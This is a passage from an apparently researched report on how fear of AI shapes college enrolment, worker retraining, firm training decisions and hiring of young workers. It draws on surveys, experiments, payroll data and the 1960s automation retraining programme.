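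The evidence for a rush into skilled trades is weaker. Durden suggests AI could bring a boom for manual workers because companies need people to build data centres. Light found that enrolment had risen in skilled trades courses and declined in fields more exposed to AI. But in spring 2026, enrolment at public two-year colleges that focus on vocational training grew by only 2.8 per cent, after two years of faster growth, while enrolment at those that mainly prepare students to transfer to four-year colleges grew by 5.5 per cent.

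Vocational colleges grew more slowly as computing declined, which suggests that fear of AI was not sending large numbers of students into the trades. However, these colleges also teach other subjects, and the enrolment figures leave out people who learn a trade through an employer without enrolling at a college. A move into electrical work could therefore be larger than the figures show.

### Whether fewer people go to college

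The share of Americans who told Gallup that a college education was very important fell from 70 per cent in 2013 to 31 per cent in August 2026. But *Americans may have soured on college* (Barshay, 2026) shows that behaviour has changed far less. The share of school leavers who went straight to college fell from 68 per cent in 2014 to 63 per cent in 2024, and most of that decade came before ChatGPT.

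More recent figures show no sudden change. In autumn 2025, 74 per cent of pupils from low-poverty schools went straight to college, compared with 73 per cent a year earlier. The figure for high-poverty schools was 51 per cent in both years. The number of 18-year-old undergraduates fell by 0.7 per cent in autumn 2026, but the number of 18-year-olds is also starting to fall, because American births peaked in 2007.

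A weak job market makes this stability harder to interpret. More people usually study when jobs are scarce, as they did after the 2008 financial crisis, when American enrolment reached a record 21 million. Young people's employment prospects have worsened since 2023, which should have pushed enrolment up. If fear of AI discouraged others from studying over the same period, the two effects could have partly cancelled out.

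People may also be choosing shorter courses. Enrolment in undergraduate certificates, many of which take a year or less, rose by 10.2 per cent in spring 2026, while total undergraduate enrolment rose by 1.3 per cent. Short courses make sense for students who expect AI to threaten most occupations, but they also suit people who cannot afford a degree or who need a qualification for their current job. The totals also do not separate school leavers from workers who are retraining.

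## Whether fear of automation leads workers to retrain

Enrolment totals cannot show how many workers retrain because they fear AI. To enrol for that reason, a bookkeeper must think that their job is in danger and that a course would help. They also need time, money and a course that leads to a job. In surveys, many workers underestimate how much of their work machines could do. Most nevertheless think training is useful, and the obstacles they name most often are money and a lack of support from their employer.

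### What workers believe about their own jobs

A survey of 18,000 people in 16 countries found that about 30 per cent of workers fear losing their job to technology, according to *Employees who fear technology-induced unemployment more likely to retrain* (Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment, 2022). Women, young people and those on lower incomes were more likely to worry.

Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, asked 4,284 Americans how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation, robots or AI in the next ten years. The average answer was 35 per cent. Among the top tenth of earners, people under 40 put the chance at nearly 50 per cent and older people at less than 30 per cent. Some of the older group may have expected to retire within the ten years.

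Workers can fear automation and still see benefits in it. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024), a survey of workers in several countries, found that they were generally more positive than negative about automation's effects on their safety, pay and job security. Americans were the most pessimistic.

*Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023) surveyed 3,012 workers in Germany in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Workers estimated what share of their occupation's core tasks could be done by machines, and the study compared their answers with experts' ratings based on 2019 technology. About two-thirds of workers guessed too low, 21 per cent guessed too high and 11 per cent came within five percentage points of the experts' rating.

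Workers in the most automatable occupations made guesses that were furthest from the ratings. Where machines could do at least half the tasks, the median rating was 75 per cent and the median guess was 30 per cent. Where machines could do less than half, the median rating was 25 per cent and the median guess was 20 per cent. The two groups' guesses were similar, which suggests that workers had little idea how their occupation compared with others.

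These ratings measure something close to AI exposure, so a worker who guesses low may still be right to feel safe. Administrative employees were rated at 100 per cent, yet office work was still among the most common kinds of employment in Germany. The ratings are also calculated as if people spent equal time on each core task, which is rarely true of a particular job.

### Whether information changes workers' plans

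Innocenti and Golin (2022) analysed the 16-country survey in *Human capital investment and perceived automation risks* and found that people who feared automation more were also more likely to intend to train outside their workplace. The link remained after they controlled for several behavioural traits. But it doesn't show that fear caused the intention, since ambitious people may both read more about technology and take more courses.

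To test this, Lergetporer and colleagues showed a randomly chosen group the rating for their own occupation and showed the others nothing. They then asked everyone how likely they were, within two years, to take at least 120 hours of further training, which usually improves skills for the current job, or to retrain for a different occupation.

| Stated likelihood | Without the rating | Effect of seeing it |
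|---|---|---|
| Further training, all workers | 40.7% | +2.3 points |
| Retraining, all workers | 27.1% | +3.4 points |
| Further training, highly automatable occupations | 37.6% | +4.6 points |
| Retraining, highly automatable occupations | 25.6% | +5.2 points |

The rating had no clear effect on workers in less automatable occupations. They were already more willing to train, so the rating closed nearly all of the gap in willingness between the two groups. The effect was also limited to people under 60, who had more years left to earn back the cost of a course.

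Workers' interest in further training rose with the share of tasks they thought machines could do, until that share reached about half. Above that, interest in further training fell, while interest in retraining kept rising. A bookkeeper who thinks a computer will soon do all the bookkeeping has little reason to get better at it.

However, when asked which occupation they would retrain for, people who had seen their rating did not choose less automatable occupations than those who had not. They had learned the rating only for their own occupation. A bookkeeper, for example, might retrain as a payroll clerk and be no safer from automation.

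In the American study, information about the risk of job loss had no effect on plans to retrain or switch occupation. Golin and Rauh told randomly chosen people the average chance of job loss that workers in the same occupation had given in a 2020 survey. Some people learned that others in their occupation were more worried than they were, and some learned the opposite.

People who received bad news became more likely to say they would join a union. They also wanted higher taxes, a larger universal basic income and more government support for adult retraining, but did not plan to retrain more themselves. Among people who received no information, those with greater fears were more eager to retrain, as in the 16-country survey, but the experiment suggests that fear itself may not be the reason.

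The two experiments gave people different kinds of information, which may explain why their results differed. A German who learned that machines could do most of their current tasks could respond by learning to do other tasks. An American who learned that colleagues expected to lose their jobs might have thought that no course would help. Subsidies may also have encouraged Germans to retrain. Since 2020, Germany's Federal Employment Agency has been able to pay up to the full cost of training longer than 120 hours, depending on the size of the firm. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

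### Truck drivers who invest more in trucking

Worried workers may also put more money into the occupation they fear losing. In *How Do Workers Perceive the Risks from Automation*, Shoag, Strain and Veuger (2021) surveyed American truck drivers recruited at three truck stops. Forty-four per cent were very or somewhat worried about driverless vehicles. Yet the most worried drivers were the most likely to plan to buy their own truck or add endorsements to their licence, such as permission to carry hazardous materials.

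Shoag and colleagues explain this as a contest for the remaining jobs. Suppose two drivers compete for work worth 3 units, and extra qualifications cost 1 unit. If neither driver buys them, they split the work and each gets 1.5. If only one does, that driver gets all the work and keeps 2, while the other gets nothing. If both do, they split the work and each keeps 0.5. Each driver does better by buying the qualifications, whatever the other does, so both buy them and end up worse off than if neither had.

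Drivers could avoid this competition by retraining at a local community college, where financial aid brings the average cost of a course close to zero. But half the drivers thought a single course cost more than $600, and about a third thought it cost at least $1,000. The drivers most worried about automation were more likely than others to seek endorsements, but not among those who knew that college was cheap.

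This result comes from a survey that only 123 drivers answered, about 36 of whom counted as very concerned. If half of those thought college was cheap, the comparison depends on about 18 drivers. The result plausibly explains why worried drivers stay, but the evidence is weak.

Even a driver who knows the true cost may have good reason to stay. Shoag and colleagues estimate the present value of future pay in each case:

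| | Driver aged 35 | Driver aged 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Trucking | $718,700 | $509,000 |
| Other work, with college | $580,800 | $363,300 |
| Other work, without college | $461,700 | $301,500 |

Suppose a driver spends $5,000 on endorsements and then has a 50 per cent chance of keeping a trucking job. For the 35-year-old, this option is worth about $585,000, slightly more than free college. For the 55-year-old, it is worth about $400,000, which is $37,000 more than college. College becomes the better choice for the younger driver if the chance of keeping the job is below about 48 per cent, and for the older driver if it is below about 32 per cent.

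The calculation assumes that truckers' pay keeps growing. If pay stopped growing, younger drivers would do better to retrain. But the calculation leaves out the option of going to college after losing the job, which would make staying in trucking more attractive. People who have not yet entered trucking face a different choice, so it is consistent for them to avoid commercial licences while worried drivers invest in theirs.

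Few drivers had a plan for retraining. When asked what they would do if they had to leave trucking within a year, 22 per cent mentioned going back to school, 28 per cent mentioned saving, and 32 per cent said they would do nothing to prepare.

### Why the workers most at risk train least

Workers whose jobs are easiest to automate tend to get the least training. Lergetporer and colleagues cite research in which 27 per cent of workers with the most routine tasks took part in further training, compared with 41 per cent of those with fewer routine tasks. They also cite Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini (2018), who used the OECD's international survey of adult skills and found that workers at risk of automation took part in less training both on the job and outside it. In *Why are employees most susceptible to automation least likely to retrain?*, Jansen, Janssen and colleagues (2025) call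 this pattern a paradox, since these workers would seem to need training most.

Underestimating the risk may be part of the reason, because telling German workers their occupation's automation risk rating narrowed the gap in training intentions. But the researchers did not track who later enrolled. At the end of the survey they offered everyone more information about courses, funding and training providers, and only 39 per cent chose to see it. People who had seen their occupation's rating were no more likely to do so than the others. Perhaps many felt they already knew enough, but looking at information takes much less effort than 120 hours of study.

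Seventy-seven per cent of German workers agreed that training was a useful way to keep up with changes in the economy. When asked about obstacles, 45 per cent cited money, 45 per cent a lack of support from their employer and 35 per cent a lack of time. Many therefore seem to decide that training is worthwhile but then not enrol.

Workers were also unwilling to give up much pay. On average, they would accept a pay cut of 9.6 per cent during a course of at least 120 hours outside their firm. If the course took three full-time weeks, they would lose about a day and a half's wages.

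Employers strongly influence who trains, since 72 per cent of further training in Germany takes place within firms. Those courses last 29 hours on average, compared with 153 hours for job-related courses taken elsewhere. A clerk whose employer offers no training may therefore have to find much more time than one who can train at work.

In highly automatable occupations, workers who had trained before put their chance of training again at 43 per cent, while those who had never trained put theirs at 32 per cent. Having trained before may make another course less daunting, or the first group may have more supportive employers.

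### What workers gain from retraining

For people who do retrain, recent American evidence is encouraging. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied courses funded under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal job-training programme. They matched each trainee with a similar person who had received only help with job searching. Both had worked in the same broad group of occupations, with similar AI exposure, and had left the programme in the same year.

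In the data for 2012 to 2023, at 2010 prices, trainees from occupations with high AI exposure earned about $1,470, or 14 per cent, more per quarter than the people they were matched with. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained roughly a third more. Trainees who aimed to work in highly exposed occupations after training gained less, about $1,040 a quarter.

In a revised version of the study that adds data for 2024, Hyman and colleagues find that the gain for AI-exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, mainly because people moved into less exposed occupations. Employers were unusually short of workers for part of that period, so the gain might be smaller when jobs are scarce.

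Caseworkers help decide who receives training, and they may choose people who would have done well anyway. The trainees and their matches had similar earnings beforehand, which makes this less of a concern but does not rule it out. The data also cover only three quarters after the programme, which is too short to show whether people stay in their new occupations.

Workers can earn more by moving into jobs more exposed to AI, as well as by moving away from them. The 2025 version estimates that 25 to 40 per cent of occupations are "AI retrainable", meaning that workers who left them for more AI-exposed ones were better paid. Legal workers such as paralegals ranked highest.

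Most of the trainees probably did not enrol in response to a forecast about automation. About a third were in a programme for people who had lost their jobs or were about to, and most of the others were in one that gives priority to disadvantaged workers. Trainees from the most exposed occupations had often been customer service representatives, cashiers or office clerks.

Taking a course can cost a clerk who still has a job much more in lost pay than one who is unemployed. In one study, AI-exposed trainees had earned about $44,000 a year before the programme and gained about $6,200 a year from training. A clerk with the same pay and the same gain who left work for a year to train would need about seven years to recover the lost wages, even if the course were free. The clerk might also gain less than the trainees did, because the study compares them with other job seekers, not with people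 who kept their jobs. Taking an evening course would reduce the lost wages, as would waiting until the job had gone, if courses and vacancies were still available.

### Who would find it hardest to change jobs

Workers who lose a job cope better if they have savings, have skills that other employers want, are younger, and live in an area with many suitable jobs. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) combines these four factors into an index of how well workers in each occupation could cope.

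Of the 34.7 million Americans in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI, 23.9 million score above the median on the index. Many of these are managers or professionals. Another 3.3 million, or 2.5 per cent of the workforce covered, have high exposure and a low score. They mostly do clerical, administrative support and assistance work.

The size of this vulnerable group is uncertain. Manning and Aguirre put it at 6.1 million in a January 2026 draft, which covered 356 occupations instead of 300. Clerical workers are the most vulnerable in both versions, so that conclusion is more reliable than either total.

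Age makes a large difference to what happens after a job loss. Henry Farber's study of the United States, cited in the draft, found that displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to be re-employed than those aged 35 to 44. Other research cited in the draft found that older people who lost their jobs were also less likely to retrain, move house or change occupation.

Manning and Aguirre use official projections of which occupations will grow when they judge how transferable people's skills are, so their index would be a poorer guide if AI threatened most occupations at once.

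### Training for the automation scare of the 1960s

The American government has funded retraining before in response to fears of automation. Unemployment rose from 3.9 per cent in 1947 to 5.7 per cent in 1960, and it did not fall back fully after recessions even when output recovered. Many Americans blamed automation, according to Kremen's *MDTA*, a history of the retraining law that followed.

Experts told Congress in 1955 and 1960 that new machines would not cause lasting harm, though some expected temporary job losses. Walter Buckingham, who directed a school of industrial management in Georgia, did not expect mass layoffs. He said the displaced worker "is the one who is not hired". Union leaders were more worried and pointed to jobs already lost. Steel output had fallen 3 per cent from its 1959 level, but employment in the industry had fallen 12 per cent.

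In March 1962 President Kennedy signed the Manpower Development and Training Act, which aimed to retrain workers who had lost their jobs to automation and other technological change. An early bill would have covered only unemployed heads of families who were over 30 and had at least five years' work experience. Kennedy's administration wanted to cover more people, partly because youth unemployment was growing. The Senate allowed some young people to receive living allowances during training, but limited 16- to 21-year-olds to 5 per cent of the money.

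The U.S. Congress' *Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962* (1962) responded to both a forecast and existing unemployment. Its opening section also declares a critical need for more trained workers in many occupations. But the programme trained people who were unemployed or underemployed, according to Walsh, in *Industry Aids Manpower Programs*. It was therefore of little use to full-time workers who wanted to leave before their jobs were automated. By September 1965 it had funded almost 9,930 projects at a cost of $607 million.

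Many participants were much younger than the experienced workers covered by the early bill. Main (1966), in *A Nationwide Evaluation of M.D.T.A. Institutional Job Training Programs*, interviewed 1,197 former trainees from classroom courses and 1,061 people who had not trained. When the courses started, 55 per cent of the whole sample were under 30, and 20 per cent were under 20. Congress later widened the programme to include high school dropouts and others (CLASP, *Workforce Timeline*).

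Main found most of the comparison group by asking trainees to name friends, neighbours or relatives who had been unemployed at the same time. After adjusting for differences such as education, Main estimated that completing a course raised the share of later months spent in full-time work by 13 to 23 percentage points. For those who dropped out, the estimated gain was 7 to 19 points.

The large gain among dropouts suggests that the courses may not have caused all of the gains. Main also found no clear effect from the length or type of training after accounting for other differences. People who signed up may have been more motivated or more able than the comparison group, and Main warned that adjusting for this could reduce the estimates.

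Many unemployed people never got to choose whether to train. About half the comparison group had not heard of the programme, and 78 per cent of those said they would have been interested. Of the people who were referred to a course by officials but never started, 31 per cent had found work or returned to an old job, and 28 per cent gave a financial reason.

Thirty-five per cent of those who completed a course said it had not prepared them at all well for their latest job, nearly always because they were working in a different field. But two-thirds said the training had helped them get work.

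The economy was booming by the time of Main's interviews, and unemployment had fallen since 1963. In 1966 the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress concluded that technology eliminated particular jobs but not work in general. It attributed earlier high unemployment mainly to demand growing too slowly. If the commission was right, the boom probably helped displaced workers more than the courses did. Its conclusion is less reassuring about transformative AI, because higher demand creates jobs only where employers still need people to do the extra work.

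## Whom firms train and hire when they expect AI to do the work

Workers learn much of their trade from their employers, so what firms expect of AI can matter as much as what workers expect. A firm that hires a beginner often spends more at first on wages and supervision than it gets back, and hopes to recover the money later. If it expects AI to be doing the work by then, it has less reason to hire the beginner.

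### Why firms pay for training

In the 1960s the economist Gary Becker distinguished between general training, such as a course in tax law, which is useful to many employers, and specific training, such as learning a firm's own filing system, which is useful only to that firm. In a competitive job market, someone who has learned tax law can demand the wage other firms would now pay, so an employer who paid for the course would gain nothing. Becker therefore expected workers to pay for general training themselves, often by accepting low wages while they learn.

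But many firms do pay for general skills. German companies, for example, spend money on apprentices who could later work for a competitor. In the late 1990s, Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke proposed that training can raise a worker's output by more than it raises their pay, because changing jobs is difficult and other employers cannot easily tell how good a worker is. If a course adds $15,000 a year to output and $5,000 to pay, the employer keeps $10,000 a year and may be willing to fund it.

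Suppose the course costs $30,000 and the worker stays for five years. The firm gets back $50,000, a gain of $20,000 before discounting. Now suppose that AI has a 20 per cent chance of taking over the task for good each year, starting with the first. The chance that the training is still useful is 80 per cent in the first year and 33 per cent in the fifth. The expected return falls to about $26,900, so the firm would lose about $3,100 by paying for the course. The firm would break even if the risk were about 16.6 per cent a year.

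A firm loses the same amount whether a trained worker leaves for a competitor or AI takes over the task. A firm that loses 10 per cent of its trained staff each year would still expect to get back about $36,900. If it also expects a 10 per cent chance each year that AI will take over the task, the figure drops to about $27,800. The training would be worthwhile with either risk alone, but it loses money with both. Even a modest fear of AI could therefore stop firms with high staff turnover from training people.

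A firm may also train people so that they can step in when AI fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm whose less skilled workers would produce more today if they left the work to AI, but would then lose their skills. The more reliable the firm expects AI to become, the less practice it gives them now. For example, an accounting firm that expects its AI software to break down once a year instead of ten times has much less reason to keep its clerks in practice. In the model's two-period version, expecting AI to become more capable when it works does not reduce practice, because the workers' skills matter only when it fails.

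### How juniors pay for their own training

Law firms have traditionally made money from beginners while training them. A firm could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews, according to economist Luis Garicano's essay *The AI Becker problem* in Silicon Continent. The young lawyer accepted less pay than the work was worth and learned the profession in return. AI can now review contracts in minutes, which takes away the work that paid for the training.

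Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, worked out when firms would keep training beginners. The answer depends on the ratio of what a fully trained person produces to what a beginner who knows just enough to outperform AI produces. If that ratio is above e, about 2.72, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI. Below that, training becomes shorter, and further advances in AI could end it.

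A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Suppose a junior works for nothing while learning and could leave at any time to earn the full value of what they produce. To keep them, the firm must teach fast enough for that value to grow by the interest rate, r, each year. If a trained lawyer produces Y a year and training lasts T years, the junior must start at Ye^(−rT). The present value of everything the junior produces during training is then

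T × Y × e^(−rT)

Longer training gives the firm more years of free work, but the junior has to start at a lower level. The firm does best when the length of training, T, is 1/r, where r is the interest rate. The junior then starts at Y/e, about 37 per cent of a trained lawyer's output. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, training lasts ten years.

Suppose a trained lawyer produces $300,000 of work a year, so the junior starts by producing about $110,000. If AI alone can produce $75,000, the ratio of the trained lawyer's output to AI's is 4, and training still lasts ten years. If AI alone can produce $150,000, the ratio is 2. The firm must then teach the junior enough at the start to produce more than $150,000, and training lasts about seven years. But if AI also raises the trained lawyer's output to $450,000, the ratio is 3 and ten-year training is profitable again.

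Luis Rayo calls this a race between the two effects in *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (Martinez, 2026). He suggests that juniors could agree to lower pay for some time after their training, or that governments could subsidise apprenticeships. The first option is difficult because, as Becker pointed out, a trained lawyer can leave.

Even if the number of junior jobs stays the same, AI can change whom beginners learn from. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models beginners who pick up an expert's unwritten know-how by working alongside them. In the model, the best experts have more applicants than places. Beginners would pay for a place, but they have no savings and cannot borrow against their future skills, so they can only offer their labour.

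Suppose a leading lawyer needs ten juniors for a large case, and AI reduces this to six. The other four find work with weaker lawyers who previously could not afford juniors. Output rises at once and nobody is unemployed, but four people learn less than they would have. In the June 2026 version of the model, this lost learning can slow later growth enough to leave people worse off overall. The result reverses if AI also saves the leading lawyer enough time to take on more work. If the lawyer can run two cases at once, twelve juniors learn from them instead of ten.

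Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the first case better, but there is little direct evidence on where displaced juniors go. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models workers who learn from the tasks they do. If people learn this way, a junior who still works under the best lawyer could learn less once AI does the drafting.

### What employers expect to do

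German tax advisers planned more training after receiving news about automation, contrary to the $30,000 example. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) surveyed them between November 2024 and April 2025 and analysed 1,736 responses. Randomly chosen groups saw expert ratings of how much of the work in their profession machines could already do. The rating for tax clerks was 100 per cent.

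Advisers who saw the ratings for all four occupations in the study raised their estimate for clerks by 13 percentage points on average. This had no clear effect on their plans to hire or dismiss people, or on the job advertisements they later posted. But the share planning further training for their staff rose from 76 per cent to about 81 per cent.

Unlike in the example, these employers expected AI to make clerks more productive. They raised their forecast of growth in clerks' hourly revenue by about 7 points. They also expected to keep most of the benefit, since their forecasts rose by 2.6 points for profits but only 0.3 points for wages. In Acemoglu and Pischke's theory, a gap like this gives firms a reason to pay for training in general skills.

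Tax advice may be a special case, however. The government fixes many of the fees, so a firm that works faster earns more by serving more clients. There were also more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk in 2023, so an employer who expects AI to replace clerks in ten years may still badly need one now.

A broader German survey in mid-2026 found more pessimistic hiring plans. For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 firms in manufacturing, technology, media and business services how AI would affect their hiring over the next two years.

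| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Beginners | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Less hiring | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| More hiring | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Rost and Stephany predicted that firms would want a larger number of experienced people to supervise AI, but more German managers expected to hire fewer of them than expected to hire more. Managers' hiring expectations also differed fairly little between beginners and experienced staff. Telling young people that AI threatens only entry-level jobs therefore oversimplifies at least what German managers expect.

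These results do not contradict those for tax advisers. The tax study measured how one new piece of information changed employers' plans, while the later survey recorded what managers already expected, at a time when two-thirds of them used AI at least several times a week.

The 2026 survey also included an experiment in which half the managers imagined a lasting need for simple work, such as maintaining data, and the other half a lasting need for work that required judgement, such as handling complicated enquiries. They then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.2 for the simple work and about half a point lower for the complex work. Managers were thus more willing to give AI the simple work, which juniors have traditionally done in exchange for training.

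The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* surveyed more than 1,000 employers around the world. About 40 per cent expected to reduce staff where AI could do their tasks, and about three-quarters planned to train existing workers to work alongside AI.

### AI courses and training for beginners

Many firms train people because of AI, but mostly people they already employ. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys firms in and around the city every August. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) and *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) report the survey's results for service firms that had used AI in the previous six months.

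| Change because of AI | Reported in August 2025 | Expected over the next six months | Reported in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laid off workers | 1% | 13% | 4% |
| Hired fewer workers | 12% | Nearly 25% | 15% |
| Hired more workers | 11% | 10–15% | 13% |
| Retrained workers | 35% | Nearly 50% | Just over a third |

Firms seem to have overestimated both how much they would retrain workers and how many they would lay off. The comparison is rough because the forecasts ran to about February 2026, while the later reports cover the next six months. But firms had overestimated layoffs before. In August 2024 about 13 per cent expected layoffs, and a year later only 1 per cent reported any.

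The share of AI-using service firms that retrained workers rose from 24 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and then stayed about the same in 2026. The number of firms retraining workers still grew that year, because the share of service firms using AI rose from 40 to 61 per cent.

Most of this training helps people do their current jobs with AI. Liberty Street Economics reports that employees learn to use chatbots, write better prompts, automate routine tasks and check the results. Some firms hire consultants, while others ask colleagues to show each other what they have tried. This training costs far less than training a graduate as an accountant, and firms benefit from it sooner.

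Suppose a short course costs $1,000 and saves the firm $2,000 in the first year. Even with a 20 per cent chance that AI makes the course useless from the start, the firm's expected first-year saving is $1,600. The same risk made the $30,000 training unprofitable. A firm that expects rapid progress could therefore sensibly spend more on AI courses and stop training beginners. Its total training budget might rise while it hired no graduates, so budgets are a poor guide to what is happening to young people. The number of recruits and the spending on each would be a better guide.

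Executives focused on cutting jobs were half as likely to invest in AI training for their staff, according to research by the benefits company Businessolver reported in Human Resources Director's *Why AI upskilling falls short when C-suite is focused on job cuts* (2026). A firm that plans to employ fewer people has less reason to train its staff, though companies in financial trouble might also cut both jobs and training.

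### Job cuts made on a forecast

Some firms have already cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do in the near future, according to a survey of executives reported in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026). Of the 1,006 executives surveyed worldwide, 60 per cent had made such cuts, according to Intelligibberish (2026).

This is much higher than the New York Fed's 4 per cent, partly because the surveys measured different things. A company can reduce its headcount without layoffs by leaving vacancies unfilled. The New York figure also covers only six months and one region. Executives may attribute cuts they would have made anyway to AI because they want to appear prepared for it.

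In a survey by the consulting firm Mercer, 99 per cent of chief executives expected AI and automation to lead to at least some job cuts within two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived*. "At least some" could mean one job in a company of 10,000. Only 32 per cent of executives thought their organisations were good at combining people with AI.

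In a study by the research firm Gartner, 80 per cent of companies had reduced their workforce, but the reductions were not correlated with higher returns (Angelo, 2026, *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*). If firms were cutting jobs because AI had already taken over the work, those that cut should be getting better returns from it. The result fits firms cutting jobs because they expect AI to do the work, though the returns might still come later.

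Layoffs could also delay those returns. A study described in Fortune (2026) analysed millions of employees' reviews of their jobs alongside companies' financial results. It found that layoffs made staff more negative about AI, and that staff attitudes to AI were among the strongest predictors of how productive a firm was with it.

Many companies also cut jobs to pay for their AI projects, according to later Gartner research reported in *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments* (Woollacott, 2026). A bank that dismisses 200 people to buy computing power expects its investment in AI to pay off, but it may not expect AI to do those people's work. Its layoffs are therefore little evidence of which occupations AI will replace.

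Employers' public explanations for job cuts are weak evidence. They have blamed AI for 112,713 American job cuts, but labour market data do not support the claim, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Even if all of these cuts came in 2026, they would be less than a fifth of the 617,189 that employers announced between January and October, a total 44 per cent lower than a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Survey*, 2026). Some companies may prefer blaming AI to admitting that they hired too many people during the pandemic.

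### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Firms can act on a forecast by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this in the records of ADP, an American payroll company. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations therefore ended up 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

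The gap came from less hiring. Compared with others their age, young people in exposed occupations became no more likely to leave or lose their jobs. Employment fell most where people mainly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it. These patterns fit the idea that AI is replacing the simple work firms used to give to juniors, and they remain when the researchers leave out technology companies.

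However, exposed jobs usually require more education, and allowing for this halves the main estimate. Without any adjustment, young people's employment fell by 18 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference was 9 points, and 6 in a second sample, where it was not statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. But the pandemic also disrupted students' education, which could have harmed graduates' prospects even without AI.

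The payroll sample may also exaggerate the national decline. For 2022 to 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in a large government survey, an estimate not clearly different from zero. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than average, and small new firms may have hired some of the young people that large firms didn't.

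A Census Bureau paper, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), found a similar pattern in government employment records. In the American industries and states most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because employers were replacing people in a smaller workforce.

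Hiring in these records fell immediately after the release. That is surprisingly fast if firms cut hiring only once AI was doing the work, since even in August 2024 only 25 per cent of service firms in the New York region were using it. Employers may have hired less because of what they expected AI to do soon. But something unrelated to AI could also have reduced hiring in late 2022.

### A decline that began before ChatGPT

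One possible explanation is the rise in American interest rates, which began eight months before ChatGPT came out. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used monthly unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad groups of occupations. In the groups most exposed to AI, the risk began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release.

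The timing matters because the conclusion depends on whether researchers account for interest rates. Frank and colleagues' model shows a large rise in unemployment risk in exposed jobs after ChatGPT's release, but the effect is no longer statistically significant when the model includes interest rates. They also looked at the LinkedIn profiles of more than 10 million people and found that graduates from 2021 onwards were less likely than earlier ones to start in exposed jobs. Those gaps also opened before ChatGPT's release.

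Frank and colleagues doubt that employers' forecasts about AI explain the rise in unemployment in exposed jobs before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. If they did, the researchers argue, unemployment in those jobs should have kept rising as AI spread. They also found that after the release, graduates who had taken courses more exposed to AI got jobs faster, and earned more if they went into highly exposed jobs.

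Unemployment claims are a poor measure of how beginners fare, though, because a graduate who has never had a job usually cannot claim. If a firm stops hiring juniors, the effect may not show up in these records. The LinkedIn data do include graduates, but they cover only job starts up to December 2024 and leave out anyone who found no job within three years.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends began to differ before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed early in the pandemic, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022, and the other 17 came later. Interest rates have since stabilised and then declined, but the gap was still widening in mid-2026. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates also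 left their estimate almost unchanged.

The Census Bureau paper attributes at most a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment to unexpected interest rate changes. The end of the pandemic boom and higher interest rates probably started the decline, and something else has probably kept it going. AI is a strong candidate, but so is remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. Rost and Stephany cite Lambert and Schindler (2026), who find that the link between AI and junior hiring weakens after they account for remote work. The ADP data show no such weakening.

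Results from outside the United States are mixed too. Rost and Stephany report that researchers found a decline among young workers in exposed jobs in Sweden. In Germany, the link was not statistically significant after researchers accounted for remote work and the recession. A study of 110 economies found that job advertisements had fallen in exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release, but it found no clear sign that advertisements for junior jobs had fallen more than those for senior ones.

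### Whether firms stopped hiring or young people stopped applying

All these studies count people who hold or start jobs, and those numbers fall if employers offer fewer jobs or if fewer young people want them. Some of the decline may therefore come from young people avoiding exposed occupations, as Salman suggests.

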